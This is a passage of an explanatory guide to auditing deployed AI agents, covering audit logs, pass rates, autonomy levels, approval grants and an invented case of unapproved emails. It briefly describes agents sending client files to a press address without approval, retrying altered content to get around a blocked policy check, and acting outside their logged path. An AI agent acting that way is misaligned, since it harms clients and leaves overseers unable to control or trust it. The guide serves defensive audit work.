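# Third-party and customer audits of AI agents: checking logs, pass rates and autonomy levels

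## What an audit of deployed AI agents examines

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to do things like search a database, edit a file, send an email or issue a payment. Companies sell agents for customer service, office work and programming, and they commonly tell buyers that the agent logs every action, that a person approves important actions and that the agent passes its tests. An audit checks such claims against records.

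Auditors of company accounts have long worked this way, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows the structure of their method. Agents are harder to audit in one respect. When money leaves a company, the bank also has a record of it, but the only record of an agent's action may be the agent's own log, and often the agent also records its own approvals.

### An email to the wrong address

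Suppose a law firm rents a document agent from a vendor to summarise one case folder and email papers to the outside lawyer on the case. On Friday, the agent emails a file of client records to a newspaper. The firm finds out on Monday, when a reporter calls, and asks the vendor what happened.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from a near relative of this case and draw three questions from it: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In most deployed agent systems, they argue, nobody can answer these with confidence. Buyers seem to have noticed. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent. Exposure of customer data was the leading reason, at 31%, and 16% pointed to a lack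 of auditability. (Sinch, which commissioned the survey, sells communications infrastructure and has an interest in the answer.)

To send the email, the model produced a request to use the email tool, with an address and an attachment filled in, and other software carried it out. That software, called the harness, runs the agent, passes on its tool calls, returns the results to the model and usually writes the record of all this. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the harness and the model as a single object under test. The vendor's explanation therefore has to go further than "the agent sent it", because the model may have picked the newspaper's address, the harness may have garbled a correct one, or the email tool may have looked up the wrong contact.

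A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the last action. A trace is the step-by-step record of a run. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript", and traces are also known as "trajectories".

The audit log, which covers more than any trace, is the stored record of the agent's actions, approvals and configuration, kept so that other people can check it later. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a briefing for heads of corporate security, includes everything from user inputs to model updates in the log. To find Friday's run in the log, the vendor needs an identifier that links the events of one request. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent on the company's Azure cloud, describes a trace ID on every custom event. A reader can use this ID to follow one request from the user's input through the agent's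 reasoning and tool calls to the response.

Even a tidy trace may not show whether an agent completed its task. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by reporting that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the law firm's trace may contain the word "sent", but somebody has to check the mail server to confirm delivery. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the harness is the only writer of the record. Unless someone has arranged a second record elsewhere, the answer to the firm's question comes from the software whose conduct is in dispute.

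### Three screens a vendor can offer

Vendors typically offer a read-only view of the live log, a dashboard of pass rates and a view of each agent's autonomy level. The firm will probably not receive the raw log.

A live audit reader is a person or program that can read an agent's log while the agent is still working but cannot change anything. The term isn't standard, and vendors use their own. The closest official term may be AI Reader, a role Microsoft announced for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Someone with that role can view each agent's usage, health and configuration, but that is less than a list of what the agent did. Redpanda's *Audit log*, a manual for its console, comes closer. It describes a table of individual events, newest first, with the time of each and the identity that made the call. The table shows the last 24 hours by default, so a firm that opens it on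 Monday has to widen the range to see Friday's events.

A log view shows the firm which actions were recorded, when they happened and under whose identity. The firm should interpret approvals carefully. Synup, whose agents draft posts and replies to reviews, warns on its help page that an approval row records a person's decision and does not by itself prove that the post or reply reached the public platform. Similarly, "approved" next to the newspaper email would show that the system recorded an approval, but not that the approver had noticed the address.

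A pass rate is the share of test runs that a grader marks as successful. The grader can be a rule, a program, another model or a person. The firm's pass-rate dashboard shows how often the agent succeeded at chosen tasks, judged by a chosen standard, but not what happened on Friday. Even with a high pass rate, an email like Friday's is not surprising. If an agent passes 99 tests in 100 and sends 2,000 emails a month, about 20 of those emails will go wrong, assuming the rate carries over to real work. It may not, and Anthropic does not take its own scores at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the transcripts.

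An agent's autonomy level describes how much it may do without a person's approval. IT-Online reported in 2026 that the consultancy Gartner was advising companies to sort their agents by autonomy level and set controls to match, because uniform controls restrict simple agents too much and more autonomous ones too little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something a designer can set independently of capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy.

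The autonomy view shows the firm what the agent was free to do alone. In Zhao's constructed records of an email much like the law firm's, the agent's configuration permits email to any domain and includes an approval step. The agent could therefore write to a newspaper, but a configuration contains no transmissions, so it can't show whether the agent did so or whether the approval step worked that day. Gaps in such a view can also mislead. Decube's *Agent details*, the manual for a registry of agents, tells users to read an empty list of connected systems as "we don't know what this agent reaches". A hurried reader would take the empty list to mean that the agent reaches nothing.

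### Who does the checking

The vendor's own staff can see the most, including the harness code, full traces, test results and history of configuration changes, but they also have a reason to prefer some findings over others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that company insiders have access but lack the credibility of someone free of conflicts of interest, while outsiders who may have that credibility usually lack access. The paper covers developers of the most advanced models and expressly excludes firms that only deploy them, but the same trade-off applies to a vendor of agents.

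The vendor's staff may not be able to see inside the model either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An agent vendor is often itself a customer of the company that developed the model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on another's model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited that model.

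The customer's compliance team checks that an agent the firm has bought or deployed meets law, contract and internal policy. It normally sees the vendor's screens and whatever exports the contract provides, but rarely the harness code or the traces behind the test scores. However, some of the best evidence may be in the customer's own systems. The law firm very likely runs its own mail gateway, the server that handles its outgoing email, and the gateway's log does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

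Sometimes the customer holds the agent's log too. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the manual for a platform on which companies run their own agents, the software only emits audit records. The operator chooses where to store them, how long to keep them and whether anyone can alter them. A compliance team in that position should ask its own IT department some of the questions it had planned for the vendor. For other records, Zhao advises buyers to ask before signing who writes each one and whether they or an auditor they choose can obtain it.

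A third-party auditor belongs to neither the vendor nor the customer, and sees only what the terms of the engagement allow. Without special access, an auditor sees very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields it tried to fill in across 30 agents. Only four of the agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. Special access lets an auditor see much more, but Brundage and colleagues find that, at least for frontier models, the terms are usually set case by case and that the company under review can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor may publish. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a way to grade it, and would require every audit opinion to be signed by a named human who has the authority to withhold it.

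### Audits, monitoring and tests

Vendors sometimes answer an audit request with test results or a description of their monitoring. Both are useful, but they don't replace an audit.

Pre-deployment testing happens before real users are involved. The tester picks the tasks and knows in advance what a good result looks like, so the tests are repeatable and a failure hurts nobody. Its weakness, in Anthropic's assessment, is that it gives false confidence when the tasks do not resemble real use. Testers have more control than auditors. For example, the framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which is for testing despite its title, runs agents against mock services, takes a snapshot of the environment before and after, and hides the scoring rules until the run is over. It collects all its evidence from channels that the agent cannot manipulate and ignores the agent's own account of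 what it did. An auditor of a live deployment wants the same kind of evidence but has to find it in whatever systems the agent touched, and cannot rerun the original events.

Monitoring happens while the agent works and is meant to detect problems or stop them. Anthropic describes it as the way to see how an agent behaves with real users, but says that problems often reach users before the monitors catch them and that there are no known correct answers to grade against. Some monitors can also intervene, such as Nian and colleagues' Aegis, which holds each tool call before it executes and then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. In their tests, it blocked all 48 attacks they had prepared, raised a false alarm on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A gate like that might have stopped the newspaper email. If it had let the email through, the firm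 would still want to know why, and an auditor would begin with the gate's record of its decision.

An auditor starts with a claim and checks whether the records support it. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring what a system or company is like, and an audit can involve either. Checking whether a person approved every external email in March, for example, is verification. Models, harnesses and users change, so a conclusion that was right when the auditor wrote it can mislead within days or weeks.

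Writers disagree on whether auditing has to come after the event. Nian and colleagues use the word for reconstructing what happened from trustworthy evidence. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, applies it to checks before, during and after a run. Before a run, the auditor has only a configuration and can check whether the agent has more permissions than its task needs. During the run, the auditor has part of a trace and can assess whether the run is likely to fail. Afterwards, the auditor can determine whether it failed, at which step and from what kind of fault. The wider usage is more practical for a customer, who may want to know about excess permissions well before an agent sends an email to the wrong person.

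Accountability and auditability are also easy to confuse. The law firm wants accountability, which means that someone can establish whether the email broke a rule and who answers for it. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish this. Nian and colleagues argue that there is no accountability without auditability. In practice, the system has to record the evidence when the agent acts, because if the harness did not store the recipient's address on Friday, nobody can add it to the record on Monday.

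They argue that auditing will still matter as models become better behaved, because many failures arise outside the model, in tools, outside services, human approvals and combinations of agents. That seems right, since an out-of-date address book would be enough to cause the law firm's trouble. Their evidence that auditing is feasible is more piecemeal. It comes from separate studies of their own tools, and they acknowledge that they have not yet audited a deployed system from end to end.

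The law firm or its auditor gains nothing from testing a log until someone has settled which statement the log has to support. A pass rate is only as reliable as the runs it is calculated from, so they need to check those runs first.

1. Fix the claim, so that records can settle it.
2. Check what the audit log records.
3. Test whether the log is complete and unaltered.
4. Read the agent's runs, live and afterwards.
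5. Recompute the pass rates on the dashboard.
6. Compare the reported autonomy level with what the agent did.
7. Judge the auditor's independence, and then the certificate or report.

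## Rewriting a safety claim so that records can settle it

The law firm can't check a vendor's claim that "our agent is safe." The newspaper email doesn't refute the claim, because the vendor can reply that the agent is safe on average, or safe when the customer configures it properly. No record could confirm it either, because even an auditor with the complete log would not know which entries to look for.

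Companies that develop AI models publish claims like this too. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that an outsider could validate 21% of them using only what the developer had released with each claim. The rest failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete or outsiders lacked the necessary access. The sample is small and concerns models, but there is little reason to expect claims on sales pages for agents to be easier to validate.

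### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy, with its version number
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule, which determines how the records lead to a verdict

"Our agent is safe" doesn't define "safe", give a time period or identify who kept the records. "A person approves every external email" also leaves unclear what counts as approval, which months the claim covers and who recorded the approvals, even though it sounds much more precise.

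All four have to be in place before anyone reads the records. Otherwise the vendor can find an email in the log without a proper approval and claim that "approves" had always included clicking a button in the chat window. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must contain, describes a similar concern in American courts, which judge a government agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later.

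Many vendor claims have the form "every action of this kind met the policy". Zhao allows three verdicts on them:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions met the policy.
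- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

One bad email is enough to contradict a claim about thousands, but supporting the claim takes evidence about every email, including evidence that there were no others. Zhao proves, in a simplified model, that records written only by the audited party can never provide that evidence.

A claim can have all four elements and still be undecidable because somebody lost a log or never recorded the information needed to check it. Nian and colleagues show that if a policy depends on a field that the log always omits, such as the recipient, auditors can't determine from the other entries whether the agent complied, however many there are.

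### Six claims that vendors make

Zhao goes through six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. Some of the evidence involves a grant or a hash. A grant is a permission from an authorization server that states what the agent may do. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file or log entry, and it changes if the content changes.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
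|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records whose identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and each control (such as the approval step) match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around the model |
| "Every external action is logged." | A log entry for each action, with details such as the recipient, that matches an independent record in both directions; every relevant action must reach that independent record | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
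| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each transmission, a user-approved grant from the authorization server that covers its details and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the action and approval records described above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
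| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and linked hashes that pass a check against keys and a checkpoint in another party's hands; a comparison with a record that the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The exact version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a rerun with the same software versions | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

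The last column matters to buyers as much as the middle one. A vendor could produce perfect evidence of approvals from people who approve everything without looking. No evidence could establish that a log is "tamper-proof", because signatures and hashes reveal changes but do not prevent them. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes something like this column for every claim, listing the mechanism behind the claim, the assumptions it needs and what it does not establish.

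The policy claim probably matters most to the law firm, and its wording makes the most difference. Software can use a log to check whether the recipient was on a list of approved addresses and whether the attachment came from the permitted folder, but a person has to read a summary to judge whether it "discloses no identifying information". The firm will get more out of an audit if its policy also includes rules that software can check, though these won't catch a client's name in the body of an email.

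Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for some products. Zhao observes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a vendor whose logging follows the law may still lack those records.

### The March emails

Zhao works through one claim in full, using records that were made up for teaching and not produced by running an agent. In the example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its document agent has much the same job as the law firm's.

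The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each email must be covered by a grant from the authorization server, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email, and grants the agent obtained on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

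Three records bear on the claim:

- The agent writes the agent log, and the operator supplies it to the auditor.
- The authorization server writes the grant log, and the firm's identity team exports it.
- The mail gateway, which every external email must pass, writes the delivery log, and the IT department exports it.

The new claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments. The agent could paste a client's secrets into the body of an email to a newspaper without affecting the verdict. A company that rewrites its own claims has an incentive to narrow them in this way, so the customer should compare the two versions and ask about anything omitted.

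The case then moves through five states of evidence, A to E. In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It allows the agent to email any domain, which is worth reporting as excessive because the task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration doesn't show what the agent did in March, so the claim is undecidable.

State B adds records for an email labelled tx-19. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorization server logged that the user Alvarez had approved grant g-5531. The agent's log entry for the email came three seconds later and includes that grant number. The gateway logged the delivery one second after that. The recipient and the attachment hash are the same in all three logs. This email met P-7, but the claim holds only if every other delivery in March did too.

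In state C, the auditor checks tx-23, which the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's entry records a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window but no grant number. The gateway delivered an attachment with the same hash, and no grant in the grant log covers it.

To contradict the claim, an auditor has to show that the agent sent at least one email that no valid grant covered. For tx-23, the agent's own log and the gateway show that the agent sent the email. The grant log shows that there was no grant, provided the log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued one. The March claim is therefore false, regardless of the other emails.

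The agent log entry for the email in state D, tx-31, also lacks a grant number and the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The agent clearly sent the email, but the authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Nobody can tell whether a grant existed, so the verdict for tx-31 is undecidable. An auditor who reported a violation would be treating the lost log as proof that no approval was given.

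The claim is undecidable in state E because the records don't show who sent one of the emails. The gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent log contains only three, even though its signatures are valid and its chain of hashes passes verification. No grant matches the fourth email, but unlike tx-23, it can't be attributed to the agent from these records because the account is shared. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account, in which case the email falls outside the claim. Settling the claim requires another record that identifies the sender, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it.

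The lost hour could also make tx-23 undecidable. P-7 lets people approve emails in advance, so a grant for tx-23 might date from well before 6 March. If Alvarez could have approved it during the hour the migration destroyed, the grant log is incomplete for the relevant period. Zhao stipulates that the log is complete for that period, but an auditor of a real system would have to ask how long grants last. If they expired after a day, the auditor would have far fewer hours to account for.

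### Why a click in the chat window is not a grant

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie each one to a grant from the authorization server. The firm might object that Alvarez approved the press email by clicking "confirm", but under this rule the click alone would not authorize it.

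When Alvarez clicks in the chat window, the agent's software displays the question, receives the answer and writes the record. If that software is faulty or an attacker has manipulated it, it could display one address and use another, or record a click that never happened. With a grant, the agent instead sends a request to the authorization server, which can send a notification to an app on Alvarez's phone. Alvarez approves or refuses there, without giving the agent any credentials. The server records the answer and, if Alvarez approved, issues a token that the agent presents when it acts.

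P-7 requires a grant that names this recipient and this file. Ordinary access tokens are usually broader. As Kasselman and colleagues explain, they work for many transactions and permit more than any one of them needs. A grant that allows the agent to "send email" would not satisfy P-7, because it shows only that somebody once trusted the agent with email.

The draft is a work in progress and imposes no legal duty. Kasselman and colleagues also concede that approvals in the middle of a task may need further design work, so a vendor may have no ready-made way to do this. P-7 contains the requirement that decides the March case. If the firm had written a policy that accepted clicks, tx-23 would not have contradicted a claim based on it. But the firm could never have supported that claim, because the agent's own software would have written the only evidence of approval.

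Brömme notes that a recorded approval is good evidence only if someone can separately verify the approver's identity, role and authority. Another weakness is that the agent sent the compliant email, tx-19, on behalf of Alvarez, who also approved the grant. P-7 allows this because it requires a signed-in person but not a second one. If the firm wants a colleague to check each email, it has to add that to the policy, because the auditor will test only what the policy requires.

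Asking for approval of every email may not help much. Zhao warns that this can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, and prefers that a person approve a limited batch through the authorization server.

### What the method takes from accounting, and what it leaves out

Zhao adapts the four elements from the rules that professional auditors follow before they take on a job. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 Revised* is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. It requires auditors to determine first, among other things, that the criteria are suitable and that the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. In Zhao's version, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

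The standard also requires criteria to be complete and neutral, so an auditor can object to a claim that the vendor has trimmed to suit itself. The client can't change the terms midway without a reasonable justification, and if the terms do change, the auditor may not disregard evidence obtained earlier. Both of these rules would apply to a firm that tried to redefine "approval" after the discovery of tx-23.

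Zhao takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness from another standard, ISA 315. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that every event that should have been recorded was. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains in a guide for exam candidates that the two tests run in opposite directions. An auditor tests the occurrence of sales by picking entries in the ledger and tracing them back to customers' orders, and tests completeness by starting with the orders and looking for them in the ledger. An auditor who went only from the agent log to the gateway would have confirmed all three logged emails and missed the fourth.

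Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and the independence of the auditor. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people relying on the report. Under Zhao's rules, an unapproved email with a lunch menu attached contradicts the March claim as much as one with client files. Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor who finds a limited problem can issue a qualified conclusion that the claim holds "except for" that problem. A compliance team that uses Zhao's verdicts should therefore report how many emails failed and what was in them.

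Sampling is a poor way to check a claim about "every" email. Suppose an agent sent 400 emails and one lacked a grant. An auditor who checked 50 at random would have a one in eight chance of finding it. If the policy is as mechanical as P-7, a program can check all 400 against the grant log instead of sampling. If a person has to read each email, the vendor and the auditor might do better to agree in advance on a weaker claim. For instance, if an agent sends tens of thousands of emails and a random sample of about 300 contains no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the emails broke the rule.

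The "independent" records in the March case come from other teams at the same firm, so the people who run the agent don't control them, but the firm's management does. The law firm is better placed because it rents its agent and very likely runs its own mail gateway.

Nobody has yet tested how well auditors would do with this method, as Zhao acknowledges. Zhao proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a set of complete records, then delete fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-sign a shortened agent log so that it still passes verification. They would count correct verdicts, correct findings of "undecidable" and false findings of "contradicted", and time each check. The test would not show how often real logs are good enough to settle a claim. Most claims about today's agents may turn out to be undecidable, which would be useful to know before anyone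 writes the method into contracts.

### What to ask the vendor

A compliance team can send these requests before signing a contract, or afterwards if it has to. Most of the requests follow Zhao's advice to buyers.

1. Write the claim out in full, with the policy text and version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and the decision rule.
2. Name the writer of each record and everyone who can change or delete it.
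3. Confirm that the customer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain these records, and state how long they will exist.
4. For each kind of action with consequences outside the system, name a record that the agent does not write. (This is also the right reply to an offer of "tamper-proof logs".)
5. Provide one approval exactly as the system stores it, and identify the software that wrote it. Does it include the recipient and the file?
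6. Wherever the word "verified" appears, explain who did the verifying, what evidence they used, how separate they are from the agent and what rule told them when to stop. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends these details for any record of an agent's actions.
7. For a claim about test results, name the version tested and give the results for each data source next to a trivial baseline.
8. State what the claim does not establish.

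Someone should read the answers carefully, because a completed form proves very little, and a false record passes every automatic format check if it is well formed. Brandes tested such a check by damaging three invented decision records in 164 different ways, one defect at a time. The check rejected every record that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope and the limits were all empty.

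If the vendor refuses access to a record required to apply the decision rule, the auditor should raise this before starting. Under the IAASB's standard, auditors must generally turn down a job if they believe the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion. The customer can then decide whether to buy the agent without that assurance, which is better than paying for a long report full of claims the auditor couldn't settle.

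### How to report an undecidable result

An undecidable finding should name the missing record and explain what it would have settled. A report on the March emails might include this:

> Email tx-31 is undecidable. The agent log contains no grant number for it, and the authorization server's log for that hour is missing. That log would have shown whether a grant covered the email.

Vendors may prefer to summarise such a result as "no violations found", which is true but misleading. Counting the email as a violation would be the opposite mistake. Zhao would have the auditor also report the lost log, but as a separate finding about record-keeping, because losing a log is a failure whether or not Alvarez approved the email.

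Even when the whole claim has a definite verdict, the report should still cover the emails that the records can't settle. Under an IAASB rule for a similar situation, auditors who lack some of the evidence but also know of a material error must describe both in their report. The March report should therefore state that tx-23 contradicts the claim, then list tx-31 and the fourth email with the record that each one lacks. The firm can use this list to make repairs. It can log the linking identifier with every email, have the gateway record which program sent each message, and have the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything. That check would have stopped the press email.

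Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show whether a violation occurred, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation itself. A customer can settle much of this in the contract by requiring the vendor to keep particular records for a fixed time. If the vendor then loses the grant log, the verdict on the email is still undecidable, but the vendor has broken the contract, and the customer can prove that without the log.

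## Checking what the audit log records

Email tx-31 from the March example was undecidable partly because the agent's log entry had no grant number and no identifier linking it to the other logs. These fields were missing because the software had never recorded them, not because anyone had tampered with the entry. The firm could have discovered this months earlier by reading a few entries.

A compliance team can check which fields the log records before it signs a contract, using entries from a trial run. This check comes before any test of whether the log is complete or unaltered, because a log that doesn't record an email's recipient won't show who received it, even if every entry is intact.

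### One entry, field by field

This is an invented log entry for the law firm's newspaper email. Each field comes with the question an auditor could not answer without it.

| Field | Sample value | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | document-agent 4.2.0, configuration 118 | Was this the agent that the vendor documented and tested? |
| Model version | the model developer's exact version name | Did the model change shortly before the error? |
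| Acting for | user Okafor | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Tool | send_email, version 7 | What kind of action was this? |
| Arguments | recipient: the newspaper's news desk; attachment hash: 7c1e… | Who received which file? |
| Result | mail server accepted message 55120 | Did the email leave the firm? |
| Approval | grant g-6102, for the outside lawyer's address | Did a person approve this email to this recipient? |
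| Policy in force | external email policy, version 3 | Which rule applied on that day? |
| Time | 12 June 2026, 16:42:07 UTC | Did the approval come before the email? |
| Correlation identifier | run 8841, step 17 | Which entries in other logs concern the same email? |

The approval in this entry names the outside lawyer, but the email went to a newspaper. An auditor can see the mismatch only because the entry includes both addresses. If the approval field had contained just "yes", the email would have looked approved.

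For each tool call, the log should record the arguments the tool received. If the harness logs only what the model requested and then garbles an address on the way to the tool, the log will show the correct address even though the file went to the wrong one. Ideally the log records both versions, so an auditor can tell whether the model or the harness made the mistake.

Small errors in the time field can matter too. In the March example, the agent logged the compliant email three seconds after the approval. If the agent's clock had been four seconds slow, the email would have appeared to be sent before anyone approved it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends synchronising clocks and comparing the agent's times with those of outside systems, such as the server that runs the tool.

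Sharif's document proposes a standard log format for agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not endorsed. The format has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the time, the type of action and the outcome. The model version is optional, as is a reference to the policy in entries about decisions, and there is no field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts. A vendor could comply fully with the March 2026 version and still leave the law firm unable to determine whose authority the agent had used.

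### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues propose measuring whether a log is good enough to support a defensible verdict. They derive five dimensions of auditability from what such a verdict has to contain: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected.

| Dimension | Main metrics |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; average share of the necessary fields in each recorded action |
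| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the log reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain that the auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 (none) to 3 (digitally signed); time it takes to verify the log |

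Suppose the law firm's agent sends 40 emails in a day and the log has entries for 38 of them. The first metric is 38/40, or 95%. Suppose an auditor also needs five fields to reconstruct an email (recipient, subject, attachment, result and time), but every entry lacks the recipient and the attachment. The second metric is 3/5, or 60%. If the vendor advertises only the 95%, customers won't know that the log omits the recipient of every email.

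The auditor can calculate the 60% from the log, but not the 95%. The figure of 40 has to come from another source, such as the firm's mail gateway, because a log can't contain a count of its own missing entries.

Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the log records phases such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In Nian and colleagues' example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent tries again with altered content, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the successful email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or got around it. Nian and colleagues also measure the length of the gaps, because a log that shows nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand. When a log shows no approval phase, the agent may have skipped the approval or the software may have failed to record it. They leave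 this problem open, though explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve it.

The chain of responsibility runs from the program that carried out the action back to the person who started the task. This chain is easy to break when agents delegate. For instance, one agent may pass a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. If the log records only the second agent's request, an auditor can't tell from it who started the task or how the add-on became involved.

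If a log is lost, the agents' own text may help a little. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the key can infer which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, they removed every agent identifier, and attribution to the right agent fell to 22% to 24%. The method has to be in place before the run, and it can't recover who received a message or whether an action was approved.

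Their definition counts a system as auditable if it reaches a minimum score on seven of the metrics. They don't say what the minimums should be, so a buyer that puts these metrics in a contract has to choose its own. Setting the same minimum for every rule would be a mistake, because a log that lets an auditor check compliance with nine rules out of ten scores 90% even if the tenth is the ban on sending client files to outsiders.

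### How one missing field defeats a whole class of rules

Nian and colleagues describe their result about fields that a log always omits as not deep but consequential. It applies to rules that software can check, and the proof has three steps:

1. List the fields that a rule depends on. "Send client files only to approved addresses" needs at least the attachment and the recipient.
2. Find every log entry that could bear on the rule, including approvals as well as emails, and pool the fields they contain.
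3. If any field on the list appears nowhere in the pool, the log can't settle the rule. The verdict is undecidable.

A field is usually missing because the log wasn't designed to record it, so every entry lacks it and the log can't be used to check any rule that depends on it. If the law firm's log omits recipients, the firm can't check whether the agent wrote only to approved addresses, whether each approval named the right recipient or whether any client's papers went to the opposing side.

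Pooling entries can fill gaps in the log. An email entry without a recipient may be good enough if the approval entry for the same email contains the address the agent used, or if the auditor adds the mail gateway's log. In both cases, the auditor matches the entries by their correlation identifier. Leaving out this identifier probably causes auditors more trouble than leaving out any other field, though it is probably the easiest to add.

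The definition is a little stricter than an auditor needs, because it requires every field before the auditor can reach any verdict. Policy P-7 in the March example required a grant that named both the recipient and the attachment's hash. If complete records showed that an email had no grant at all, the auditor could report a violation without knowing the hash. The auditor would still need the hash to confirm compliance and to find some other violations.

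### A security scan and a speed test

Nian and colleagues believe that few agents have logs that would pass such a check, but their survey did not measure this. They report using their own code security scanner on six prominent open-source agent projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted input from the model without validating it.

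They argue that a system with such flaws can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That seems too strong, since a tool can run a malicious command while the log records it accurately, which is what an auditor would want. The findings are also unconfirmed, and the scan placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings and then classified 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. The survey gives buyers reason to doubt the security of open-source agents, but it doesn't show how many agents omit important log fields, and it didn't include commercial products.

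The speed test is more directly useful, because it shows that a vendor can't reasonably claim detailed logging would make its agent too slow. It measured Aegis, a gate for tool calls that also writes a signed entry containing the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A run with 50 tool calls would therefore take about half a second longer, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds for a single response.

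The test doesn't measure the overhead of storing the entries, protecting the personal data in them or waiting for people to approve actions. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the whole chain of delegation, and it has no built-in way to recover a lost log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, and the law firm's document agent is probably not one. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include recruitment, creditworthiness and the administration of justice, but that the last mainly concerns courts. An agent that screened the firm's job applicants would very likely be high-risk.

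Four articles matter to an auditor:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.
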